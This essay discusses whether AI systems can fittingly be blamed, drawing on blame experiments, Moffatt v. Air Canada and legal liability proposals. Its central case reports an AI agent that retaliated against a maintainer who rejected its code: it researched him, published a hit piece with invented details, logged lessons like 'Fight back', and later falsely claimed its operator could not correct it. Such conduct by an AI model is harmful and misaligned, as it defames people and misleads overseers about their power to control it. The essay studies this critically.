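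Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that they too measured what people report, not what they do. The students in the Robovie study did react in person, but some of their anger may have been frustration at losing $20. Researchers could try to separate frustration from resentment by telling some students that a faulty camera had caused the miscount. Resentment should then fade, because the robot has an excuse, but frustration should remain as long as the prize is lost. Researchers could also ask students whether they would rather play again with Robovie or with an identical robot. Someone who resented Robovie in particular might prefer the other one.

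### From blame to blameworthiness

If these tests did find real resentment, they would show that people will extend blame to machines, but a property theorist could still say that those people are making the same mistake as a court that hanged a pig. Stuart and Kneer accept that this willingness doesn't settle whether machines are proper targets of blame. They reply that the habit will acquire moral and legal significance anyway if it spreads. That is probably true, but a widespread mistake can have the same effect.

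Unless some form of the process view is true, the findings are irrelevant to whether blame is fitting. Even if it is true, the average rating matters less than the standards participants used to reach their ratings. Stuart and Kneer's participants cared whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, whatever kind of agent he was. Carro and Lagnado's participants cared who had decided to hack the accounts. If these are the standards of our practice of blaming, a process theorist can argue that a machine that really met them would be a fitting target of blame.

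But the same standards count against punishing the machines in Lima and colleagues' stories, because participants thought those machines were barely aware of what they were doing. And few people would defend blaming a user less because the AI had two parts. A process theorist therefore has to separate the standards people would stand by from the reactions they would take back, and can't do this from a single rating. Long interviews like those in the Robovie study might help. After accusing the robot of lying, a student spent fifty minutes answering questions about what it was, what it could feel and whether it was accountable, so she had time to take the accusation back if she hadn't meant it.

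## The software agent that attacked a programmer

Most participants in these experiments had only read about the machines they judged. In February 2026 an AI agent attacked a real programmer, who had to work out for himself what had attacked him. He reproached it in public and it apologised, which neither the sow of Falaise nor the K5 could do.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. He told the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts on his blog, The Shamblog. Projects like his had been getting a surge of poor code from AI tools, so Matplotlib accepted new code only if a human took part and could show that they understood it. An AI agent with an account called MJ Rathbun then proposed a small change that,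 by the agent's own measurements, cut the running time of one operation by 36%. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a new platform that lets language models act across the internet with little supervision.

Shambaugh closed the request because he had reserved the task for human beginners. He had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself. (The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having anyway.)

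The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had searched his record and found similar improvements of his own, including one of only 25%. It called him a hypocrite, speculated that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as fact. It then left a link on the Matplotlib page with the advice "Judge the code, not the coder", which Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) reproduces. The agent's own log of the episode, *Two Hours of War* (2026), files these steps under "Counterattack" and lists lessons including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

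Shambaugh replied to the agent itself. He explained why the project keeps some tasks for newcomers, told it that publicly accusing someone of prejudice was an inappropriate response to a rejection, and suggested that it ask for clarification next time. He said he would show it grace and hoped for the same in return. But he also wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. He treated the agent much as an adult might treat a rude child, correcting it directly but holding the parents responsible.

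In *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, dated the same day as the attack, the agent wrote that it had crossed a line and had been "personal and unfair". It promised to read a project's policies before contributing and to keep its replies "focused on the work, not the people".

### The operator

For six days nobody admitted to running the agent. Then its operator wrote to Shambaugh anonymously, and he published parts of the statement on The Shamblog. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, fix them and blog about its work. When it reported a comment, they usually told it to reply without consulting its operator. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and said they had reacted to the criticism only by telling the agent "you should act more professional". The Decoder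 reports that the operator apologised, though Shambaugh thought the apology half-hearted.

The operator also shared the agent's "soul" document, the plain-English file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down was added.

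Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human had pretended to be an AI. His main evidence was a record of the account's activity, described in an earlier post on The Shamblog. The account had worked day and night for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours into that stretch.

Others were more sceptical. Gizmodo noticed a template on the agent's blog, with blanks for the topic and the main insight, which suggested that someone had been telling it to blog. The operator admits this, but it doesn't follow that they asked for an attack. A reader of Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. This is a fair point, since the operator is anonymous and there is no public log of their exchanges with the agent.

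### Whom people blamed

About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link to its post without reading the full exchange. They blamed Shambaugh because they believed the agent's account of what he had done. So the agent could easily get people to blame someone else, whether or not it could be blamed itself.

Several readers of his blog blamed the operator. One compared the operator's defence to that of someone who pulls a trigger without looking and then denies responsibility for hitting anything. Another thought the operator's conduct was closer to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it. The operator is at fault in much the same way in both comparisons, but the agent is a weapon in the first and, in the second, something that acts for itself but is exempt from blame. A third reader didn't think such agents were malicious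 and considered them victims.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists two deployers of the system: an unknown person and MJ Rathbun. If the agent deployed itself, Shambaugh's rule that the deployer is responsible would make the agent responsible. The operator's statement makes this unlikely, since the operator had set the agent up and could switch it off.

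### Could it explain itself?

Altehenger and Menges argue that blame can start a useful conversation even if its target never joins in. MJ Rathbun did join in, giving reasons for the attack and conceding the point after a rebuke. Someone who read only the text might think that blame had worked as it should.

The apology closely matches the content of the rebuke. Shambaugh had mentioned the burden of reviewing code, trust and the health of the community, and the agent listed "review burden, community goals, and trust". He had also told it to ask for clarification, and it wrote that doing so was the right move. This shows that the agent could pick out what he was objecting to, which a dog with a guilty look may not be able to do. But a language model can summarise almost any complaint in the first person. The operator's instruction to be more professional may also have prompted the apology,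 if the agent received it early enough.

The agent apologized but left the attack online, when taking it down would have been a better sign of remorse. Shambaugh reads this as evidence that no human was managing the blog, because a person who wanted to make peace would probably have deleted the post. Leaving it up also makes the apology less convincing, just as you would doubt a colleague who said sorry for a cruel notice about you but left it pinned to the office door.

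Researchers could test such apologies much as Horowitz tested the guilty look. They would make two copies of the agent as it was before the rejection, let one attack a maintainer in a closed environment, have the other accept the decision politely, and then send both the same angry rebuke. If both confessed to crossing a line, a confession would not show whether the agent had crossed one. If only the attacker confessed, the agent would at least be keeping track of its own conduct.

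The agent's explanations are harder to assess because they changed. It wrote in its log that it was resisting discrimination, but in its apology it said that it had escalated when it should have asked a question. Later, in a comment that Shambaugh found confused, it argued that its operator bore less responsibility because the operator had given it guidance only after the attack. It also said that it had deployed itself, and that an operator can do little to correct an autonomous agent except add a note to its instructions. The last claim was false, since the operator could also shut it down.

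Something other than these may have driven the attack, such as the line in the soul document about not standing down, the many indignant blog posts that language models learn from, or a private instruction from the operator. With software, we can check more directly than by asking. The neuroscientist Paul Verschure proposes changing the process that supposedly produced a decision and seeing whether the decision changes as predicted, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion*.

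Researchers could run the agent a hundred times with the line about not standing down and a hundred times without it. If the attacks almost disappeared without the line, then the line helped cause them, whether or not the agent mentioned it. Researchers could also test the reason the agent gave. If it attacked Shambaugh because he had rejected its code on the grounds that an AI wrote it, it should attack less often when a maintainer rejects the code for being slow. If it attacked just as often, its talk of discrimination would look like an excuse for a reaction it would have had anyway.

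Nobody seems to have run this experiment, and it would be hard to do now. Researchers would need to know which model wrote the attack, and that isn't in the public record. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

So the agent was answerable in the weak sense that people could ask it for reasons and get relevant replies. Shoemaker's answerability requires that the agent had weighed its options. The replies don't show that it had, because a system that had weighed nothing could also have written them.

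### What could it learn from blame?

McGeer thinks blame is justified partly because it improves the people who receive it. Blame might change three things in an agent like MJ Rathbun, and they don't necessarily change together.

The rebuke in Shambaugh's reply became part of the text the agent was working from, so it could affect what the agent did next. But according to the soul document, the agent would "wake up fresh" each session, with its files as its only memory. Unless the agent saved something to those files, the effect of the rebuke would end with the session.

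It can also change those files. The agent published two lists of lessons with the same date, one about fighting back and documenting future incidents in support of "AI contributor rights", and the other about respecting maintainers' boundaries. What it did next would depend on which lesson, if either, it wrote into its memory. It carried out no other attacks that Shambaugh knew of, and went on offering code to other projects. That might be because it had taken the apology seriously, but its operator had also told it to work things out with maintainers and not to waste effort on arguing, so a few more days of good behaviour can't show which explanation is right.

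Blame is least likely to affect the trained model. The agent combined its own files with language models that companies had already trained, and a dispute on a Matplotlib page does not alter those models. Another agent with the same model and a similar soul document would treat the next maintainer as if Shambaugh had never rebuked the first agent. The rebuke could affect the model only if a developer acted on it, for example by training the model not to write personal attacks.

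Even that wouldn't guarantee more regard for people like Shambaugh. If graders mark down abusive posts, a model might come to give weight to the person under attack, or it might learn only what graders dislike. The two can look the same during training. The difference would show if the model found a way to hurt someone that graders didn't recognise as abuse. For instance, a calm article about Shambaugh, with no insults but a few misleading statistics, might damage his reputation more than the original rant did. An agent that had learned only to "act more professional" might treat such an article as an improvement.

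Brandenburg's example of Earl and his crying mother suggests that a reproach can make sense even if it brings no lasting improvement. An agent that forgets each session may be like Earl in that a rebuke could still change what it does for the next hour. But Earl also minded that his mother was crying. Although the agent admitted that it had been unfair to Shambaugh, its posts don't establish that it minded what it had done to him.

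### Which agent attacked him?

Blame can stay with a wrongdoer only if the wrongdoer persists. Shambaugh's story includes a contrasting case. The technology magazine Ars Technica covered the attack in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The magazine retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 comments followed, and Shambaugh thought the commenters knew whom to be unhappy with and why. The reporter had one name and one career, and would have to live with the mistake.

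MJ Rathbun, by contrast, was "ephemeral" and "editable" and could be "endlessly duplicated", as Shambaugh put it. The name might refer to the account, the files, the program running at the time or the language model behind it. People rarely need to distinguish such things when they blame one another.

Suppose the operator had copied all the files the day before the attack and started a second agent from them. The second agent has the same soul document and would have done the same thing, but it hasn't attacked anyone. It would be odd to demand an apology from it. But if disdain responds to character, the second agent seems to deserve as much disdain as the first, since they have the same character. Attributability could therefore extend to every copy, though only the agent that carried out the attack would be accountable for it.

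A copy made the day after the attack is more puzzling. It would have the same record of the attack as the original and would describe the attack as its own act. Either could apologise, and with enough copies Shambaugh could receive a hundred sincere-sounding apologies for one wrong. He would have no reason to prefer the original's unless he cared which program had been running on which machine.

The operator rotated between models from different companies, so one company's model may have written the attack and another's the apology. If the model is the agent, the apology may have come from a model that had done nothing wrong. If it isn't, what stayed the same from the attack to the apology was a set of files and an account name.

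That might be enough. A new director can apologise for what a ferry company did under the old one, because the company keeps its name, rules and obligations when its staff change. We could regard MJ Rathbun as an organisation whose one employee can be replaced. But a company also keeps its assets and its entry in a public register, so its victims can find it and claim some of those assets. MJ Rathbun had no assets and no such entry. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and asked GitHub, the site that hosts the code, not to delete its account, so that a public record would remain. The account became inactive. However, anyone with the files could restart the agent under another name, free of its bad reputation.

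Registration would help with the first problem, since a tag linked to a particular set of files and a particular owner would identify the agent people were complaining about. Shambaugh wants rules of this kind, along with liability for operators and a duty on platforms to enforce them. The rules would have to cover copies of a registered agent. If each copy needs its own tag, a complaint against one leaves the others' records clean, but if they share a tag, one bad copy can ruin the reputation of a thousand that behaved well.

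Giving an agent something to lose is harder. A reader of The Shamblog suggested that projects charge AI agents about $100 in Bitcoin for each submission, which would make people more cautious about deploying them. Another reader wondered whether a determined agent would extort the money from strangers. Until an agent has its own aims that money would help it achieve, the fee penalizes the operator rather than the agent.

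This also limits the practical argument for AI personhood, that an agent with no traceable owner should be accountable itself. For six days MJ Rathbun seemed to have no owner, and Shambaugh could have held nobody else to account. But if the law had let him sue the agent, he could have recovered only what someone had set aside for it. The operator would also have had less reason to come forward. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* warns that personhood would encourage such "responsibility laundering".

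### Six tests of autonomy

Verschure asks what an agent must be able to do before anyone treats it as responsible, rather than what people can do to it. In two papers in a Royal Society journal, *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* and *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, he argues that free will is a set of abilities for controlling one's own behaviour, and that each comes in degrees. Science X's *Free will is not an illusion but a control achievement* explains these abilities using the example of someone who finds a lost wallet while rushing to work. The last column applies the abilities informally to MJ Rathbun.

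| Capacity | The person with the wallet | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Imagines the owner's worry | Planned for Shambaugh's response, but gave no sign of picturing how he would feel |
| Endogenous drive | Has needs and goals of their own, such as getting to work | Pursued goals that its operator had supplied, though it could edit its own file |
| Leeway | Thinks of going to the police or posting a notice | Could attack, apologise or (as it later wrote) ask for clarification |
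| Normative self-governance | Holds back from keeping the money | Mentioned the code of conduct only after breaking it |
| Diachronic integrity | Acts on a long-standing commitment to honesty | Resolved to fight back and to make peace on the same date |
| Experiential ownership | Recognises the choice as their own | Wrote "I", as any chatbot can |

Verschure wouldn't accept a table like this as a test, because it relies on what the agent wrote and did. His proposed tests, called ESRA, start from the assumption that a system has neither autonomy nor responsibility. Researchers then interfere with the mechanism behind each capacity and check whether the system changes as the theory predicts. A system that performs well without the predicted internal change counts as a mimic. Each capacity can be too strong or too weak, and in Verschure's view the dangerous system is the one that has a capacity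 without its proper limits. An agent that never stands down, for example, has too much commitment.

Verschure applied his framework to two AI-related security incidents from 2026. He concluded that the systems fell short on at least three of the six capacities, and that the incidents pointed to failures by developers, not to "an AI with a will of its own". He thinks no current AI system has everything responsible autonomy requires, because people still supply its goals and norms and can override them.

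An incident alone, however, is weak evidence that an agent lacks a capacity. Someone who keeps the wallet also failed to restrain himself, and we blame him because he could have done better. If breaking a norm showed that an agent couldn't govern itself by norms, every wrongdoer would be exempt from blame. Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the incident. They would want to know whether MJ Rathbun could have recognised beforehand that the attack was wrong, and whether recognising this would have stopped it from attacking.

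*Can AI systems have free will?* uses a shorter list of conditions, requiring only intention, choice and control, and concludes that free will in AI is much less far-fetched than people might expect. MJ Rathbun looks like a plausible candidate for free will on this list, provided that it really chose the attack. But the list isn't meant to be sufficient for moral responsibility, so it conflicts less with Verschure's than it seems to. Shambaugh would have needed the agent to have some grasp of why it shouldn't have attacked him and some prospect of remembering this, and Verschure's additional requirements about norms and lasting commitments are closer to that.

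Experiential ownership is the most doubtful of the six. List wouldn't require it. Someone who shares Shoemaker's view of anger might require even more than Verschure does, because an agent could recognise an act as its own and still feel nothing for the person it hurt.

The tests also need access that outsiders often lack. According to The Brighter Side of News, a capacity can remain undetermined if researchers can't inspect the system, and much of the experimental work is still to come. MJ Rathbun's models are unknown, so most of its results would be undetermined, which is different from failing. ESRA does start from the assumption that a system isn't responsible, but this is best understood as putting the burden of proof on those who say it is. Verschure gives a practical reason for the assumption, which is that people who wrongly hold a machine responsible may overlook those who built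 or ran it.

The operator in Shambaugh's case can be faulted without testing the agent. The operator let MJ Rathbun interact with strangers, told it not to ask before replying, and kept it running for days after it had attacked one of them. That would be careless even if the agent had passed all six tests.

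## The airline that disowned its chatbot

MJ Rathbun's operator could avoid answering for the agent by staying anonymous. A company whose name is on the website can't do that, but it can still try to argue that the machine was responsible. Air Canada came close to arguing this in a small-claims case about a chatbot that had misled a grieving customer.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of getting their ticket. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, and applied for the difference on 17 November. But the chatbot had also linked to a web page with the airline's actual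 policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt still didn't get the refund.

The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where Christopher Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, found for Moffatt. The airline had argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but hadn't explained why. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". (The phrase "separate legal entity" is his, not the airline's.) He answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. (By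 the decision's own figures, the damages should have been $670.88, because two slips in the addition each took off $10.)

The airline's argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. Taken literally, the argument also covered human staff, so a customer misled by a telephone agent would have had no claim either. But employers are generally responsible for what their employees do at work.

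In the legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental development because earlier law had dealt with automated tools that people programmed in advance. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers didn't need to know this to decide the case.

### How blaming a machine can help its owner

Moffatt asked the airline for the money and doesn't seem to have blamed the chatbot. The airline, which stood to pay, tried to separate itself from the chatbot. Joanna Bryson (2025), a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, has long warned that people use AI to avoid responsibility. She objects to discussing responsibility gaps as if AI were a newly discovered disease or species, when people choose how to design and use it. In 2017 she, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant wrote that AI legal personality would be "the ultimate shell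 company". A shell company has little or no business of its own, and people sometimes use one to distance themselves from debts or wrongdoing.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, gives the example of a self-driving car that is a legal person. Its manufacturer could say that the car should pay for the accidents it causes, and victims would get nothing if the car owned nothing.

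In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Jan Wasserziehr thinks that people can escape responsibility even without a change in the law. When we treat an AI system as a moral agent, he argues, we forget that it is a tool built by people with their own, often commercial, interests. He thinks everyday language encourages this, as when people say that chatbots "hallucinate". An airline that says its chatbot hallucinated seems to be describing something that happened to the chatbot, which sounds much better than saying that the airline gave customers a false refund policy.

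The economist John Quiggin makes a similar complaint about an AI agent's breach of computer security at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in 2026. In a Guardian column reposted on the blog Crooked Timber, he contrasts the panic about the agent with the reaction when failures at two telephone companies left many Australians unable to call emergency services. In that case, everyone blamed the companies rather than their computers. Quiggin wants either the person who gave the agent its instructions or the company that produced it to pay for the damage. If nobody can tell which was at fault, he would make each liable for the full amount and let them divide it between themselves. He expects companies to be much more cautious once they have to pay, and perhaps to stop giving agents passwords or the power to make payments.

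This charge of "responsibility laundering" is a serious one because it doesn't depend on machines being blameless. Even if Air Canada's chatbot had deserved blame, the airline would have benefited from having customers direct their anger at it, and the chatbot would have lost nothing. So someone could accept that blaming a machine is sometimes fitting and still think we should avoid doing it. (Wasserziehr also thinks that AI can't be morally responsible, but that is a separate claim.)

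The charge depends on the excuse working, and it didn't work for Air Canada. Quiggin also recalls that in the 1960s people routinely said "the computer made a mistake", until the public realised that someone had given the computer bad information or a badly written program. People may learn to see through excuses about AI agents too, but it could take longer because nobody can inspect a large model and find the faulty line of code.

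### Is there only so much blame to go round?

The charge also assumes that the more we blame a machine, the less we blame people. Carro and Lagnado's experiment with a careless developer showed that this isn't always true of blame, and Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that it isn't true of responsibility itself either.

Kiener proposes that you are answerable for a harm if you caused or helped to cause it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. You needn't have been at fault. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Shoemaker says this driver isn't answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgment. Kiener thinks the child's parents can still ask the driver what happened and whether he took care, and that it would be callous of him to reply that it had nothing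 to do with him.

To explain why, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today but can't, the reason still applies, so you should take them tomorrow or, failing that, apologise. Similarly, the driver's obligation to guard against hitting people still matters after the accident, and answering for what happened is part of the next best thing he can do.

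Many people can meet this condition when an AI system causes harm. Suppose Carol designs a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car mistakes a break in the fog for a clear road, speeds up and skids. The crash would not have happened without both the software and the tyres, so Carol and Dan both have to answer for it. Neither can use the other as an excuse, because responsibility, unlike a pie, doesn't have to be cut into smaller shares when more people are involved (an image Kiener takes from Michael Zimmerman). The testers, interface designers and safety consultants may be answerable too. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

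If he is right, a machine could be responsible without making anyone else less so. But Bryson and Quiggin worry about whom people pursue. Two burglars can both be fully guilty, yet one may go free because the police stop looking once they have caught the other. Similarly, Kiener points out that nobody has time to question everyone who is answerable for an AI accident, and that picking out a few would be arbitrary and unfair. He suggests that someone in a suitable position could volunteer to answer for it. List's liability agreements would settle in advance who does.

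Moffatt avoided this problem by dealing only with Air Canada, even though several people may have written the refund policy, built the chatbot or checked its answers. The problem is harder to avoid when one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third puts it on a website.

### Five layers of human choice

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposed in 2026 that courts trace harm in such cases back through five layers of human decisions, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. The last column shows what courts might ask about a chatbot like Air Canada's.

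| Layer | What people decide | A question about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should try to achieve | Did developers reward accurate answers, or short conversations? |
| Training and alignment | Its data, design and feedback | Did anyone give it the current refund policy? |
| Deployment | Who uses it, for what, and with what safeguards | Should it have answered questions about refunds at all? |
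| Use | What to ask it or tell it to do | Did the customer ask an ordinary question or try to trick it? |
| Ongoing care | How to monitor it and respond to problems | Had other customers already complained? |

At each layer, Hilbert would ask whose decision it was, whether it caused harm that someone could have foreseen, and how to divide responsibility. Making one of these decisions doesn't by itself make someone liable. But if a company could have foreseen the kind of mistake its chatbot made, it can't escape liability just because it didn't predict the exact sentence.

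Hilbert admits victims would often struggle to prove their case, and suggests some remedies. If several companies' contributions to the harm can't be separated, courts could borrow from American law on hazardous waste, which sometimes makes one polluter pay for a whole clean-up. If the evidence is hidden inside a company's system, a court could presume the company was careless unless the company shows otherwise.

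He thinks courts can do all this without deciding whether a machine thinks. That seems right if the aim is to find people who should pay. But it doesn't follow that the machine has no responsibility of its own, since adults can be to blame for what they do even though other people shaped them.

According to BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm*, the philosopher Hyungrae Noh, of Pusan National University in South Korea, argues that programmers, users and AI agents share a duty to deal with harm, even when nobody foresaw it. Noh accepts that AI systems have no intentions and don't understand the moral meaning of what they do, but draws on theories that don't model agency on human beings. Sharing the duty is meant to help correct errors quickly and prevent them from recurring.

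It is hard to see how Air Canada's chatbot could have had such a duty, since it relied on the airline to update it. A more capable agent might check its own work and report mistakes. But if it doesn't understand why mistakes matter, a requirement to report them falls on the people who build it, just as a law requiring smoke alarms in rented flats puts the duty on the landlord.

Noh's proposal could also reduce what people have to answer for, unless everyone agrees with Kiener that holding one party more responsible doesn't make the others less so. Compensation does have a fixed total, and somebody had to pay Moffatt's $650.88. American juries also treat fault this way when they divide it into percentages after an accident, since the shares have to add up to 100 and a larger share for one party leaves less for the rest.

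### What mock jurors did with the machine's share

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to a machine's share of the fault when the law doesn't let it have one. They recruited 199 people in the United States online and taught them a simple version of legal fault. An act counted if it was careless, if the harm probably wouldn't have happened without it, and if that kind of harm was foreseeable. Each person then judged two of four stories in which someone had lost $100,000. The experiment had three phases:

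1. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the person who used the AI system, the company that had developed and deployed it, and the system itself.
2. The researchers told them that the AI system wasn't a legal person and couldn't bear fault. They then divided the fault between the other three.
3. Participants learned some legal rules about compensation and divided the fault again, while a calculator showed how much each party might have to pay.

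In the first phase, 190 participants passed attention checks on both stories, and 69 of them (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. The results depended heavily on the story.

| Story | What happened | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel, and the AI later reproduced long excerpts for other users | 39.6% |
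| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked the AI to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records | 37.1% |
| Fake kidnapping | A fan made fake recordings of an influencer's voice, some without AI, and a scammer used one to get money from her husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | The AI suggested a safe diet with a warning about kidney disease, but a friend added advice to fast, which harmed the victim | 9.5% |

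Some of the explanations were what Bryson might fear. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data and didn't blame the company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another reasoned that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. Participants who thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel gave the AI at most slightly more of the fault than other participants did. This is some evidence against the idea that people blame machines mainly because they see them as human.

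Three participants started with the same division of fault for the leaked manuscript, but in the second phase they reassigned the AI's share differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, revised | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, revised | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, revised | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

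The first participant assigned the AI's whole share of the fault to the company. The third assigned the company even less fault than before and more than doubled the victim's share. Many courts reduce a victim's compensation in proportion to their fault, so the novelist could have recovered up to $90,000 under the first participant's verdict but only $75,000 under the third's.

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. It isn't obvious whether the second participant's answer counts as leakage. If a company should be responsible for its AI as an employer is for an employee, it should take on all 15 points, so 8 have leaked. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers (73%) that had given the AI some fault.

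The alternative is to treat the AI like a bankrupt defendant, whose share American courts usually divide among the others in proportion to their fault. Here, that means multiplying each remaining share by 100/85, as the second participant did, apart from rounding. By this measure, only the third participant's blame leaked, and the overall figure falls to 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (Two answers had given the AI all the fault, which left no proportions to preserve.) The range from 27% to 73% therefore reflects a disagreement about how much blame the company should take on. Rivers in effect took the stricter view of Air Canada, since he gave the chatbot no share.

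The experiment doesn't show that blaming the AI made things worse for victims. To test that, the researchers would need a group who never had the option of blaming the AI. They would also need a group who divided the fault twice, with the AI included both times, because people may change their minds when they judge a story again.

Some of the leakage may also have been reasonable. In the kidnapping and weight-loss stories, the researchers deliberately gave the company no causal role in the harm. A participant who moved the AI's share of the blame to the friend who had recommended fasting may have decided that the friend was the one at fault.

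The study is also a limited guide to real juries. The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, worked alone and read only short descriptions, whereas jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. Because the participants were applying a legal definition of fault, their answers are weak evidence of whom they resented.

In the third phase, some participants learned about rules with a sharp cut-off, such as one that denies victims any compensation if they are even slightly at fault. This rarely changed the outcome. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who hadn't learned about such a rule. But one person raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the other defendant's share too, and justified this by citing a promise by the company that wasn't in the story.

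Nguyen and colleagues recommend the same rule as Quiggin for companies and users who are careless with generative AI, which would let victims recover the full amount they were owed from either one. The rule would help when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

The law on employers suggests another solution. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%, and the court held the employer liable for the combined 64%. If courts treated AI systems the same way, jurors could assign blame to the machine and the company would still be liable for that share.

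### Electronic persons

A court could add the machine's share to the company's without making the machine a legal person, something that can have its own legal rights and duties. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special status for robots, under which the most advanced might be "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. That year, Saudi Arabia also gave citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia, a move Chesterman regards as a publicity stunt.

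The law has not followed these suggestions. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, report that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on their status. Recent legislation assigns liability to companies. A new European directive treats AI systems as products and makes companies liable, without proof of negligence, for those released from 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. For discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems have influenced, a Colorado law due to take effect in January 2027 divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. Nguyen and colleagues say that no American jurisdiction has yet adopted strict liability for AI products.

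Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and none should for now. He would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require companies to set money aside for possible harm. Computer programs can already make contracts on people's behalf without being legal persons.

Klaus Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin, in *Philosophical Reflections on AI Responsibility*, reject electronic persons because they think responsibility requires a degree of reason, freedom and autonomy that AI won't have in the foreseeable future. This objection is good if electronic personhood is meant to recognise a machine as morally responsible, but weaker if it is only a way to compensate victims, since a fund can pay people without being free or rational. Bryson's objection then matters more, because someone has to put money in the fund.

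Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates companies, and could create electronic persons in the same way, but it recognises human beings as persons because of what they already are. They expect some future AI systems to put pressure on the current rules, for instance if people want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance. But giving a robot a company's legal status wouldn't show it was blameworthy.

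For now, a bigger problem for victims may be proving that a person or company was at fault. Petrin (2026) finds that existing corporate liability law can mostly adapt to AI, but is harder to apply where it depends on a particular human failing. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had been negligent, which wasn't difficult because its website gave two different answers. But if an airline tested its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot still invented a refund, the customer might lose a negligence claim, even if nobody suggested blaming the chatbot. A rule that made airlines liable for whatever their chatbots tell customers would protect both that customer and Moffatt.
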